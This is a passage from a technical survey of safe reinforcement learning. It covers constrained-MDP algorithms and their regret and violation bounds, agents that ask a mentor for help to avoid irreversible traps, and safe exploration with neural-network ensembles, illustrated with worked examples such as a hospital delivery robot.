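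Suppose a hospital robot makes one delivery a day by one of two routes. The corridor earns 0.4 points, and the robot spills its load on 2 per cent of trips. The ramp is faster and earns 1 point, but the robot spills on 30 per cent of trips. Each spill has a cost of 1, and the expected cost per day must not exceed 0.10. The robot can therefore use the ramp with probability at most 2/7, because 5/7 × 0.02 + 2/7 × 0.30 = 0.10. At that probability it earns about 0.57 points a day on average, the most that any policy within the limit can earn. Because the best policy is random, no fixed penalty for spills can replace the limit.

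The limit applies to an average, so the robot can stay within it and still spill its load on any day. In this literature, "zero violation" means that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. If a crash counts as a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.001, a learner with zero violation over 10,000 episodes may still crash about ten times. The theory allows for these crashes because a new episode follows each one.

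### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

*DOPE* (2021) points out that an optimistic bonus for rarely tried actions can lead an agent to choose a policy that is unsafe in the real environment. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost, for an agent that already knows where its actions lead. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to an agent that doesn't know this in advance.

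Their first algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost c₀ is below the limit. This is its backup policy. In each episode, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. It averages past observations to estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities.
2. It raises each estimated reward and each estimated cost by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state at that step. An action it has seldom tried therefore looks both rewarding and costly.
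3. It calculates the backup policy's cost from the raised estimates. If this is still at least halfway from c₀ to τ, the agent follows the backup policy for the episode.
4. Otherwise, it uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most τ, and the agent follows that.

Every true value stays within its margin of error throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. When this holds, no policy's true cost exceeds its raised cost, so the agent has zero violation.

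This caution reduces the agent's reward. When its estimates have an error of about 1/√N, the agent must stay about that far below the limit, which it can do by mixing the best policy with the backup policy. If the limit is 0.10, lowering the average cost by 0.01 requires using the backup policy one day in eight if that policy costs 0.02, but every day if it costs 0.09. The loss per episode is therefore proportional to 1/√N divided by the safety margin, τ − c₀. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K is about 2√K, the total regret over K episodes is of order √K/(τ − c₀). A run a hundred times as long has about ten times the regret, so the average loss per episode falls to a tenth.

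The reward bonus has to be larger than estimation error alone would require. Early on, the best policy looks too costly, so the algorithm excludes it. A large enough bonus makes a permitted mixture of the best policy and the backup policy look at least as good as the best policy, so the agent keeps collecting the data it needs to become less cautious.

The constants in the proof make the published algorithm very slow. Suppose a problem has five states, two actions, five steps per episode and ten million episodes, the total cost cannot exceed 5, and the backup policy's cost is one unit below the limit. At 95 per cent confidence, the published formula requires the agent to follow the backup policy for roughly 1.85 million episodes before trying anything else. Later work has narrowed the margins of error. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents DOPE+, which had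 less regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes of a three-state problem. Its proved regret bound is also lower by a factor of about √H.

### How many trials it takes to approach the limit

The simplest confidence bound for a cost between 0 and 1 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. After n measurements, the true average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the hospital robot tests a third route and measures an average cost of 0.06. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true cost is no more than 0.10, it needs an error of at most 0.04, so n must be at least 3.69/(2 × 0.04²), or about 1,150.

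| Measured cost | Distance from the limit | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 290 |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 1,150 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 4,600 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 18,400 |

Halving the distance between a route's cost and the limit quadruples the number of measurements needed to certify the route. At one delivery a day, certifying a route with a cost of 0.06 takes more than three years, and one with a cost of 0.08 takes more than twelve.

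Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the costs. If every cost is either 0 or 1, a binomial calculation can certify the first of these routes after 250 trips with 15 spills. But a learner also has to check many actions repeatedly, and each check is another chance to be wrong. Under Zheng and Ratliff's formula, certifying a single action at a measured cost of 0.06 takes about 13,500 measurements by the 100,000th step, with ten states, four actions and one kind of cost.

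Showing that an action rarely fails takes many trials, even if every trial succeeds. An action that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 5 per cent chance of getting through about 3,000 attempts without a failure, so a learner needs about 3,000 failure-free trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 0.001. A single failure raises the number to about 4,700. Even an action with a true rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If each failure destroys the robot, the designer has to get this evidence from other robots or from a simulator.

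A learner with a limit on expected cost can test a new policy before certifying it, by choosing randomly between that policy and a backup at the start of each episode. Zuo and Stradi (2026) analyse such a rule in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. If the backup policy costs at most β, the new one costs at most w, and the limit is α, the agent follows the backup with probability (w − α)/(w − β), which keeps the expected cost at or below α. When the robot knows nothing about the third route, w is 1, and it can take that route about one day in twelve. Once it has lowered w to 0.20, it can do so on 44 per cent of days.

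If the measured cost stays at 0.06 and the simple Hoeffding bound applies throughout, the robot needs about 1,700 days to make its 1,150 test trips. With a backup policy whose cost is 0.09 instead of 0.02, it needs about 5,600 days. This method is more suitable when the possible failure is a spill than when it is a crash, because each test trip may carry a high risk even though the average over the coin toss is within the limit.

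### Putting a price on cost

Sometimes the learner knows that a strictly safe policy exists and what its cost is, but not which policy it is. For this case, Liu and colleagues propose a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which assigns a weight to cost and adjusts it after every episode. The agent follows the policy with the highest reward minus weight times cost. The weight rises when the estimated cost exceeds the limit and falls when the estimated cost is below the limit, but it never goes below zero.

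In a simplified version, the hospital robot prefers the ramp as long as 1 − 0.30 × price is greater than 0.4 − 0.02 × price, which is true for any price below about 2.14. The price rises by 0.20 after each day on the ramp, because the ramp exceeds the limit by that amount, and falls by 0.08 after each day in the corridor. The price therefore climbs to about 2.14 and stays close to it. The robot then spends two days in seven on the ramp and the other five in the corridor, which keeps the average cost at exactly the limit of 0.10.

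The actual algorithm has to estimate the costs, and this time it lowers its estimates instead of raising them, to encourage exploration. It is pessimistic about the limit instead. In episode k, the agent aims for a cost of τ − εₖ, where εₖ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. Over K episodes, the total tightening grows in proportion to √K, as do the errors from estimation and from the lag in the price, and it is large enough to cancel them. Liu and colleagues prove that regret is again of order √K and that total violation stays below a constant, however long the run.

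That constant can be very large. The proof allows the agent to exceed the limit by any amount until εₖ falls to half the safety margin. In the earlier five-state problem, this takes about 520 million episodes by the published formula. The agent would probably do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### When good episodes cancel bad ones

The total violation in that theorem is the sum of cost minus limit over all episodes, so episodes below the limit offset those above it. Each week, the hospital robot exceeds the limit by 0.20 on two days and stays 0.08 below it on five, for a total of zero. Its regret also comes to zero over the week, because it earns 0.43 points more than the best safe policy on each ramp day and 0.17 less on each corridor day. By both measures the robot has learned perfectly, even though it exceeds the limit two days a week.

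*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) gives a plainer example, with an agent that is one unit above the limit in every second episode and one unit below it in the others. After 100 episodes its total violation is zero, although it has broken the limit 50 times. Many kinds of harm do not cancel out like this. For example, a low dose of anaesthetic on Tuesday does not undo the harm of an overdose on Monday.

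The stricter measure adds up only the amounts by which the agent exceeds the limit. By this count, the robot's violations come to 0.40 a week, or about 21 a year. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) were the first to prove that a method with an adjustable penalty can shrink the average violation per episode to zero on this measure. But their bound on the total grows as K^0.93 over K episodes, so after a million episodes the bound on the average falls only to about 40 per cent of its starting scale.

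Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, reduce the total violation to nearly a constant. They explain that the tightening used by Liu and colleagues no longer works when extra safety in one episode cannot offset a violation in another. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, chooses a tightening that shrinks no faster than the error it has to cover in each episode. It also adds terms that damp oscillations in the penalty on violations, like the weekly swing between the ramp and the corridor. The agent loses more reward as a result, since the regret bound grows as K^(5/6). Over a million episodes, leaving out constants, K^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √K.

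Even the stricter measure counts expected cost, which can give odd results. A robot that chooses the ramp with probability 2/7 each morning has an expected cost of 0.10 every day and no violations. On average, it spills as often as the robot that uses the ramp every Monday and Tuesday. The stricter measure rules out a policy that is known in advance to be too dangerous for that day.

Some methods deliberately let gains in some episodes cancel losses in others. If an agent must not earn much less in total than an existing policy, it can follow that policy at first, build up a surplus, and use it to offset losses from later experiments. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) rules this out by applying the requirement to every episode, because a surplus from earlier walks does not protect a robot from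 damage on the next one. Its algorithm, StepMix, mixes the existing policy step by step with an optimistic one, and with high probability never violates the requirement.

StepMix has the same order of regret as an unconstrained learner, plus a term that hardly grows with K. It avoids most of the regret that comes from approaching the limit because here the limit is on reward. The best policy earns at least as much as the existing one, so it lies well inside the limit, whereas the hospital robot's best policy lies exactly on it. Li and colleagues also show that the agent can extract its starting policy from enough records of safe behaviour.

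### Limits at every step

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, apply the limit to every state the agent visits instead of to an episode's expected cost. Each state has an unknown cost that the agent can measure only by visiting the state. If that cost is above the limit, each visit adds the excess to the total violation. The agent knows no safe action at the start, so some violation is unavoidable.

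The SUCBVI algorithm treats a state as safe until measurements show with high confidence that its cost is above the limit. It then works backwards from the last step, marking a state as potentially unsafe if every action there has led at least once to a state already marked unsafe or potentially unsafe. The agent avoids both kinds of state where it can and chooses the most rewarding of the remaining actions. This calculation gives the viability kernel for a run of fixed length, based on what the agent has seen so far.

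The total violation over T steps in an environment with S states is of order √(ST), and Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some gap, the total stops growing. The agent needs about 1/gap² visits to recognise such a state, and each visit violates the limit by the gap, so each state adds about 1/gap to the total. A gap of 0.1 means around 100 visits and a total violation of 10, while a gap of 0.01 means around 10,000 visits and a total of 100. Mildly unsafe states therefore add more to the total than clearly unsafe ones, because the agent takes longer to recognise them.

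Wei and colleagues study the same kind of limit in environments with too many states to list, where the agent estimates an action's cost from similar actions. Their method also penalizes estimated cost, but only the part above the limit, and it never lowers the penalty's weight. The agent assumes that untried actions are safe, so it tries risky ones early and avoids them afterwards. Wei and colleagues call this aggressive exploration and argue that it makes most of the run safer. Violations still grow with √K, which they prove is the slowest growth possible.

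Early violations are worth accepting only if the agent survives them. Wei and colleagues assume that every state has at least one safe action, even if the agent doesn't know which it is. This excludes the case of the cart that can no longer stop before the edge. They note that earlier methods for limits at every step kept the agent safe throughout learning, but one required a known safe action in every state and another a known set of safe transitions.

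### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) shows that a learner that knows a safe policy can avoid violations in every episode, even in large environments that a linear model can describe. The learner needs that policy only rarely, in a number of episodes that grows with the logarithm of K, the total number of episodes.

Zuo and Stradi separate two safety margins that earlier bounds often treated as one. The margin of the agent's starting policy is d, and the largest margin of any policy is ρ. Suppose the hospital robot starts with a route that costs 0.09 and does not yet know about the corridor, which costs 0.02. Then d is 0.01 and ρ is 0.08.

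Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a safer backup policy, using the weighted coin to stay within the limit. It keeps an optimistic estimate of the largest margin available and a pessimistic estimate of the margin of the policy it is testing. When the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, it adopts the tested policy as its backup and starts to pursue reward.

They prove that the regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), with zero violation in every episode, even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this bound is 12,500 + 1,250 for the hospital robot over a million episodes. If the robot had kept its first backup policy, the bound would be √K/d, or 100,000. A poor starting policy therefore hurts much less in a long run than older bounds suggested.

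No algorithm with zero violation can avoid the second term. The proof uses two environments with the same two untested actions. One action is much safer than the other, but which one is safer depends on the environment. A policy that is safe in both environments can try these actions only with a total probability of about d/ρ. Each trial gives information of order ρ² about which environment the agent is in, so an episode gives about dρ on average. The agent therefore needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to identify its environment.

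An agent that starts without a safe policy can also learn one, but it violates the limit while learning. Zuo and Stradi list a violation bound of order 1/ρ⁴ for an earlier algorithm of this type, where staying under the limit at some times does not offset violations at others. The bound does not grow with the length of the run, but halving ρ makes it sixteen times as large.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that if the final policy may exceed the limit slightly, learning a good policy takes about as many episodes as it would with no limit. The number is of order SAH³/ε², where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps per episode and ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. If the final policy may not exceed the limit, the number grows by a factor of H²/ρ², where ρ is the largest margin by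 which any policy can stay within the limit. With ten steps per episode and a ρ of 1, the agent needs 100 times as many episodes. This strict guarantee covers only the final policy. During learning, they bound only the net violation, so episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it.

Most of these methods also rely on restarting after each episode. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) removes the restarts and measures average reward and cost over one continuous run. Its bound on total violation grows with the square root of the number of steps, so an agent can keep violating the limit for as long as it runs, though at a falling average rate.

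## When learners can ask a mentor for help

Most of the learners in the previous section start with a policy they know to be safe or return to the start after every episode. An agent that can do neither, in an environment that contains traps, must learn about danger another way. It can, for example, ask a mentor to act for it. A mentor's time is limited, so theorists look for agents that ask less and less often without becoming reckless.

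### A mentor who never enters a trap

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a bound on regret for an agent that can ask a mentor for help. At each step, the agent either acts itself or lets the mentor act. When the mentor acts, the agent sees which action the mentor took and which state followed. The agent knows how much reward each state gives, but not how the environment responds to actions or how the mentor behaves. It has a finite list of hypotheses that each describe both, and one of them is true. There are also finitely many states and actions.

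The mentor must meet two conditions in every state. It must never take an action that reduces the reward the agent could earn in the long run, which rules out entering traps. It must also take one of the best long-term actions with a probability above some number ε. Even a poor mentor can meet both conditions. For example, where there are no traps, a mentor that picks among four actions at random qualifies with ε = 0.2. An agent that always delegated to this mentor might never earn much, so the agent has to learn from the mentor and then do better.

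Kosoy's algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks all its remaining hypotheses. If any of them implies that the mentor would never take this action in this state, the agent delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities after every observation, including what the mentor chose to do.
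4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

Suppose the agent reaches the unmarked fork from the opening section with two hypotheses. In one, the drop is on the left and the mentor always goes right. In the other, the drop is on the right and the mentor always goes left. Whichever way the agent wants to go, the mentor would never go that way under one of the hypotheses, so the agent delegates to the mentor. The mentor goes right, and the agent can discard the second hypothesis after delegating only once.

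Cohen and colleagues describe this agent as taking an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there, but the published test is looser. For example, if the mentor's behaviour at one fork rules out every hypothesis in which the mentor would avoid turning right at the next, the agent may turn right there without having seen the mentor do so.

The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so each delegation gives it some information. Because its initial uncertainty is limited, so is the number of times it can delegate. Kosoy proves that regret, as a share of the highest possible reward, is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor, and that the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) with high probability. For example, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the agent look 10,000 times further ahead,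 but the number of delegations grows only tenfold and the bound on regret falls to a tenth.

The constants in the regret bound are large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and four actions, the mentor takes a best action at least one time in ten, and a recoverable mistake loses the agent about nine points. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the worst-case bound on regret is below 100 per cent only for an agent that looks more than 320 million steps ahead. The designer also has to set η and the length of each plan for a particular discount factor, so the same agent cannot keep improving just by running for longer.

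An agent that discards unlikely hypotheses risks discarding the true one. With ten hypotheses and an η of 0.001, the chance of this is at most 0.9 per cent, but if it happens, the proof no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid traps. If the agent never discarded any hypotheses, a single far-fetched one could keep it delegating for a very long time.

### Mentee asks when it has something to learn

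Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent guaranteed to learn every environment would destroy or incapacitate itself. They then proposed Mentee, an agent that leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. Mentee considers every computable environment, so the same state may never come up twice and Kosoy's test would not help. It assigns a probability to each environment and to each policy the mentor might be following, and the mentor's true policy must be among those it considers. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward under these beliefs.

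At each step, Mentee hands control to the mentor with a probability that rises with how much it expects to learn, much as Inq's chance of exploring does. If it expects four units of information from one step of mentoring, and the designer has set the exploration constant to 0.1, one-step handovers add 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 to the probability. This contribution grows in proportion to the expected information up to a cap, which is 1/2 for one-step handovers, 1/6 for two-step handovers and 1/12 for three-step ones. The caps for all handover lengths add up to 1. Mentee considers longer handovers because some facts, such as what lies at the far end of a tunnel, take several steps to discover.

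Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero because, as with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that the value of Mentee's policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what following the mentor would earn, and it would switch if its own policy were doing worse. The proof gives no rate, so a designer cannot use it to work out how many hours of the mentor's time to set aside. Like the optimality standards in the section on general-purpose learners, the comparison starts from wherever the agent is now, even if that is a trap.

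The researchers tested an approximate version of Mentee on the ten-by-ten grid where BayesExp, Inq and an agent based on Thompson sampling had all fallen into traps. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave one point with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and the other three agents. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps. This lost it some reward, because the mentor often led it away from a dispenser and it was slow to return.

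The test was easy in some respects. The mentor knew every trap, and its exact policy was one of the roughly 4 × 10¹¹⁷ that Mentee considered. The three rival agents also explore as if nothing could destroy them. The researchers did not include an ordinary Bayesian agent, which explores only when it expects more reward from exploring and would have been harder to beat.

Mentee can still be destroyed while exploiting, that is, while following its own plan to earn reward. Cohen and colleagues say that only its exploration is safe, because when exploiting it may generalise badly from what it has seen. Its rule for asking adds to this risk, because the probability of a handover depends on what Mentee could learn by following the mentor and not on how risky its own plan is. If it has nothing more to learn from the mentor's habits, it may set off without asking on a route the mentor has never taken.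 Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent addresses this gap by also handing over whenever its own best plan looks bad enough under its pessimistic beliefs.

### Surviving every round

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that tries to maximise its chance of surviving the whole run. In each round, the agent observes a situation and then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action the mentor would take. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far, so the product of the payoffs is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

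Multiplying the payoffs is much stricter than averaging them, because a small risk in every round becomes a large one over a long run. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's. They want both this gap and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to shrink to zero as runs get longer.

They assume that the mentor's action in one situation works nearly as well in a similar one. If two situations are a distance D apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × D, where L is a constant. They call this assumption local generalization, and it serves the same purpose as Lipschitz continuity did for the rover.

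This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent that asks the mentor for help at a rate that shrinks to zero, there are environments in which its regret tends to 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly does not survive even though the mentor is certain to.

Suppose situations are random points on a line of length 1, L is 1, and a run lasts a million rounds. The environment divides the line into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen by a coin toss, is safe. The other is harmless at the section's ends but carries a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Because both actions are harmless at the ends, the right action can change from one section to the next without breaking the similarity assumption. The agent therefore learns nothing about one section by exploring another.

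If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get one. It can only guess in those sections, and half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of ending the run, so the agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving about 450,000 of them.

With 10,000 well-placed questions, an agent could learn the right action in every section, but a different environment could have more sections. The construction needs many more sections than questions, so that the agent must guess, and many fewer sections than rounds, so that each guess is risky enough. Some number of sections meets both conditions whenever the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks to zero, so in general the agent can avoid failure only if it keeps asking at a constant rate. The agent fails even if it knows L and every future situation in advance.

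### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The mentor's policy in this construction is arbitrary, set by a separate coin toss for each section. A real mentor's policy is usually more regular. For example, a driver might brake whenever the cart is within a certain distance of the edge, so the agent would only have to learn that distance.

Theorists measure the complexity of a set of possible policies by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every combination of answers. The driver's braking rules have a VC dimension of 1, because any rule that brakes at 10 metres also brakes at 5. The policies for 10,000 independent sections have a VC dimension of 10,000, and this dimension grows without limit as runs get longer.

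Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can succeed if the set has a finite VC dimension and the situations are random enough, meaning that no group of situations is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose the exact situations, the set must instead have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner even if the learner finds out the right answer every time. The driver's braking rules fail this stricter condition because an adversary can always choose a distance between the longest at which the driver is known to brake and the shortest at which the driver is known to coast.

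These are also the standard conditions for learning a policy when no mistake is catastrophic. So an agent that could learn the mentor's policy in a harmless world can also learn it in a dangerous one, provided it can ask for help and similar situations call for similar actions. When a single number describes the situation, regret in the published bounds shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3) over T rounds, while the number of questions grows roughly as T^(5/6).

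The agent must know the set of policies in advance, but it needs neither L nor a prior probability for each environment. Kosoy's agent and Mentee both rely on such probabilities, which are hard to compute in complex environments.

### From survival to reward

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve nothing. Plaut and colleagues also treated the agent and the mentor as facing the same sequence of situations, whereas a driver who turns left sees a different road from one who turns right. They ended their 2024 paper by asking whether an agent could earn high reward in one long run with irreversible actions while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* answers yes under similar assumptions.

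Its definition of regret compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start, so an agent that falls into a trap no longer counts as successful for making the best of it. The number of states can be infinite, which is necessary if the agent never sees exactly the same state twice.

The proof is a chain of three reductions. Each shows that an agent that can solve one problem can also solve a harder one. Suppose a run lasts a million steps, each state is a single number between 0 and 1, there are two actions, L is 1, and the mentor follows one of eight known rules.

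The first reduction starts from an agent that learns the right action after every step and makes no irreversible mistakes. The agent can follow a majority vote among the rules that are still possible. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most three mistakes. The reduction replaces this constant feedback with questions at random times. If the agent asks about 31,600 times, or on 3.2 per cent of steps, it makes on average about 32 mistakes for each one it learns from, and at most about 95 in total.

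The second reduction makes those mistakes less dangerous. Before it acts, the agent looks for the nearest state in which it has recorded the mentor taking the action it plans to take. If that state is more than 0.001 away, the agent asks the mentor, which adds about 2,000 questions. Each remaining mistake then adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 0.095.

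The third reduction turns low risk into high reward without changing the algorithm. The agent never sees any payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the bound on risk holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption. The proof applies this bound to payoffs that stand for the probabilities of moving into particular groups of states, which shows that the agent's states are almost as good as those the mentor would have reached. Total regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on risk, so here it is at most about 95,000 points out of a possible million.

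By the same calculation, an agent in a run of a trillion steps would lose at most 0.3 per cent of the possible reward and ask the mentor for help on about 0.1 per cent of steps.

The table shows the main term, without constants, of the theorem's bound on the share of steps in which the learner asks for help. These figures depend heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a state.

| Numbers that describe a state | Run of a million steps | Run of a billion steps |
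|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 50 | 87% | 82% |

The bound on regret per step shrinks at the same rate. An agent that tracks 50 numbers may therefore need its mentor almost all the time, because its questions have to cover a 50-dimensional space. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* suggests that demonstrations recorded before the run could supply many of the answers, but nobody has yet included them in the proof.

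The agent also learns only to predict what the mentor would do and never uses the rewards, so a mediocre mentor will produce a mediocre agent. Kosoy's agent eventually comes close to the best policy even if its mentor rarely follows that policy, but it needs a finite list of hypotheses and a mentor who never enters a trap.

### Mentors who err, answer late or do not know

Kosoy assumes a mentor who may waste time but never takes an avoidable irreversible risk. Suppose the real mentor crosses the icy patch from the opening section once a year, with a 1 per cent chance of going over the side, although there is a safe way round. All the agent's hypotheses assume a mentor who takes no such risks, so the agent concludes that crossing is safe. If it crosses every day, it has less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving a year. A small risk taken by the mentor can become a large one when the agent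 repeats the action more often.

Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make any kind of mistake, but their guarantee is then weaker. A mentor who risks catastrophe once in a million rounds has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million of them, so even an agent certain to fail would have a regret of only 0.37. They argue that a dangerous application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to abandon it.

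Adding mentors doesn't necessarily help. Ebtekar and Cohen allow several mentors, and their agent aims to avoid only what all of them would avoid. A second mentor can show the agent useful skills that the first one lacks. But if one careless mentor causes a dangerous event, the event is no longer unprecedented, and the agent may later cause it too. When the agent randomly hands over control, each mentor has a fixed probability of being put in charge. A designer can lower this probability for a less trusted mentor, which delays that mentor's mistakes but doesn't rule them out.

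All these models also assume that the mentor responds within the same step. If a human driver takes two seconds to answer, a cart at 4 m/s travels 8 metres in the meantime and then needs another 4 metres to brake. An agent with a slow mentor needs something safe to do while it waits, such as following a backup policy. Frequent questions are also a problem. At ten decisions a second, the agent in the million-step example would ask its mentor a question about every three seconds for almost 28 hours.

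A mentor can avoid a danger without knowing about it, so Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who acts to one who watches and vetoes dangerous actions. They agree that a veto is better if the mentor can recognise every danger as it arises, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But in a complex environment, a mentor may not see the danger when the agent begins a disastrous sequence of actions. The mentor may never carry out that sequence itself because it is long and unfamiliar, and an agent that imitates the mentor closely will avoid it too. Mentee gives up some of this protection for a chance to outperform its mentor.

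### States that look alike

The similarity assumption fails if two states look almost the same but require different actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3.1 millimetres is usually about as likely to be cancer as one of 3 millimetres. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, an agent that compared sizes directly would wrongly treat the two as similar. According to the paper, a better description of the spots would represent them as very different.

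This reply is right in principle, but someone must still find the better description. The agent needs only a reliable measure of how far its present state is from those it has asked about, not the description itself. Such a measure would be a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which the paper calls a major open problem. If a camera produces nearly identical pictures of wet track and black ice, an agent that has seen its mentor drive fast on wet track will fail to ask for help on the ice.

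A larger L preserves the assumption but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the two pictures are 0.01 apart, and driving fast is safe on wet track but carries a 50 per cent risk on ice. L must then be at least 50 instead of 1. In the million-step example, this raises the bound on added risk from 0.095 to almost 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To bring the bound back to 0.095, the run would have to be more than six million times as long. The designer can run the algorithm without knowing L, but nobody can then tell whether the guarantee limits the risk in a given run.

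Dropping the assumption altogether makes the problem impossible to solve. Plaut and colleagues consider a case where the payoff is 1 if the agent does what the mentor would do and 0 otherwise, so any mistake is fatal. Even when the set of policies is simple and the situations are random, an agent that asks for help less and less often cannot avoid every mistake.

*Learning When Not to Learn* gives an agent without a mentor the option to abstain, so it does nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar. The paper's regret bound also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Abstaining protects an agent that can decline a task, but not one that must act to avoid failure, such as a moving cart that has to brake before it reaches the edge.

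## Safe exploration with neural networks on simulated and real robots

An agent without a mentor has to judge danger from its own model of the world. The rover could use a Gaussian process because it explored a small map and took only a few hundred measurements. A race car that makes 60 decisions a second, or a robot that steers by camera images, produces far more data than a Gaussian process can handle. Engineers use neural networks instead, but nobody can prove a limit on how wrong the networks' predictions may be.

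### Five networks that agree

Engineers often estimate this uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. The networks' predictions are similar where data are plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere, so the robot uses the standard deviation of the predictions as its estimate of uncertainty.

Suppose the cart has only braked from speeds of up to 2 m/s, and five networks predict that it needs 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 metres to stop from 4 m/s. The standard deviation is 0.14 metres, so a cart that adds two standard deviations to the mean starts to brake 4.3 metres from the edge. If its brakes fade at higher speeds and it needs 5 metres, it goes over the edge. The networks have a similar structure and learned from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake.

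Unlike the ensembles described here, Gaussian processes come with a theorem that gives the conditions under which their bounds hold, though a Gaussian process with the wrong constants can also mislead a robot. Engineers can check an ensemble's bounds against new data and widen them if they are too narrow, but those data come from places the robot has already visited, and the bounds matter most in places it hasn't.

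An untrained network is even less reliable. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) describes it as impractical to keep a robot safe with a network that starts from random weights and has no other knowledge. Designers therefore give the robot data or a policy from another source before it starts to explore.

### Counting violations during training

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei published Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box among obstacles. They proposed that researchers report the costs an agent incurs throughout training as well as those of its final policy. A robot that hits 10,000 vases while learning and none afterwards would appear perfectly safe if researchers measured only its final policy. In a typical task, each step in a hazard zone or in collision with a vase adds a cost of 1. Researchers often set the limit at 25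 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot that spends 25 steps of every episode in a hazard zone counts as safe.

### Four routes past the tyres

ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL are recent systems that learn a model of how a robot moves and plan with it. They differ mainly in how they choose the next policy. Suppose a small car has to reach a goal behind some tyres, its cost limit is 10, and its model gives the following predictions for four routes.

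| Route | Reward | Highest plausible cost | Total uncertainty along the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide of the tyres | 50 | 4 | 1 |
| Close to the tyres | 60 | 9 | 3 |
| Along the far wall | 40 | 8 | 6 |
| Between the tyres | 90 | 14 | 8 |

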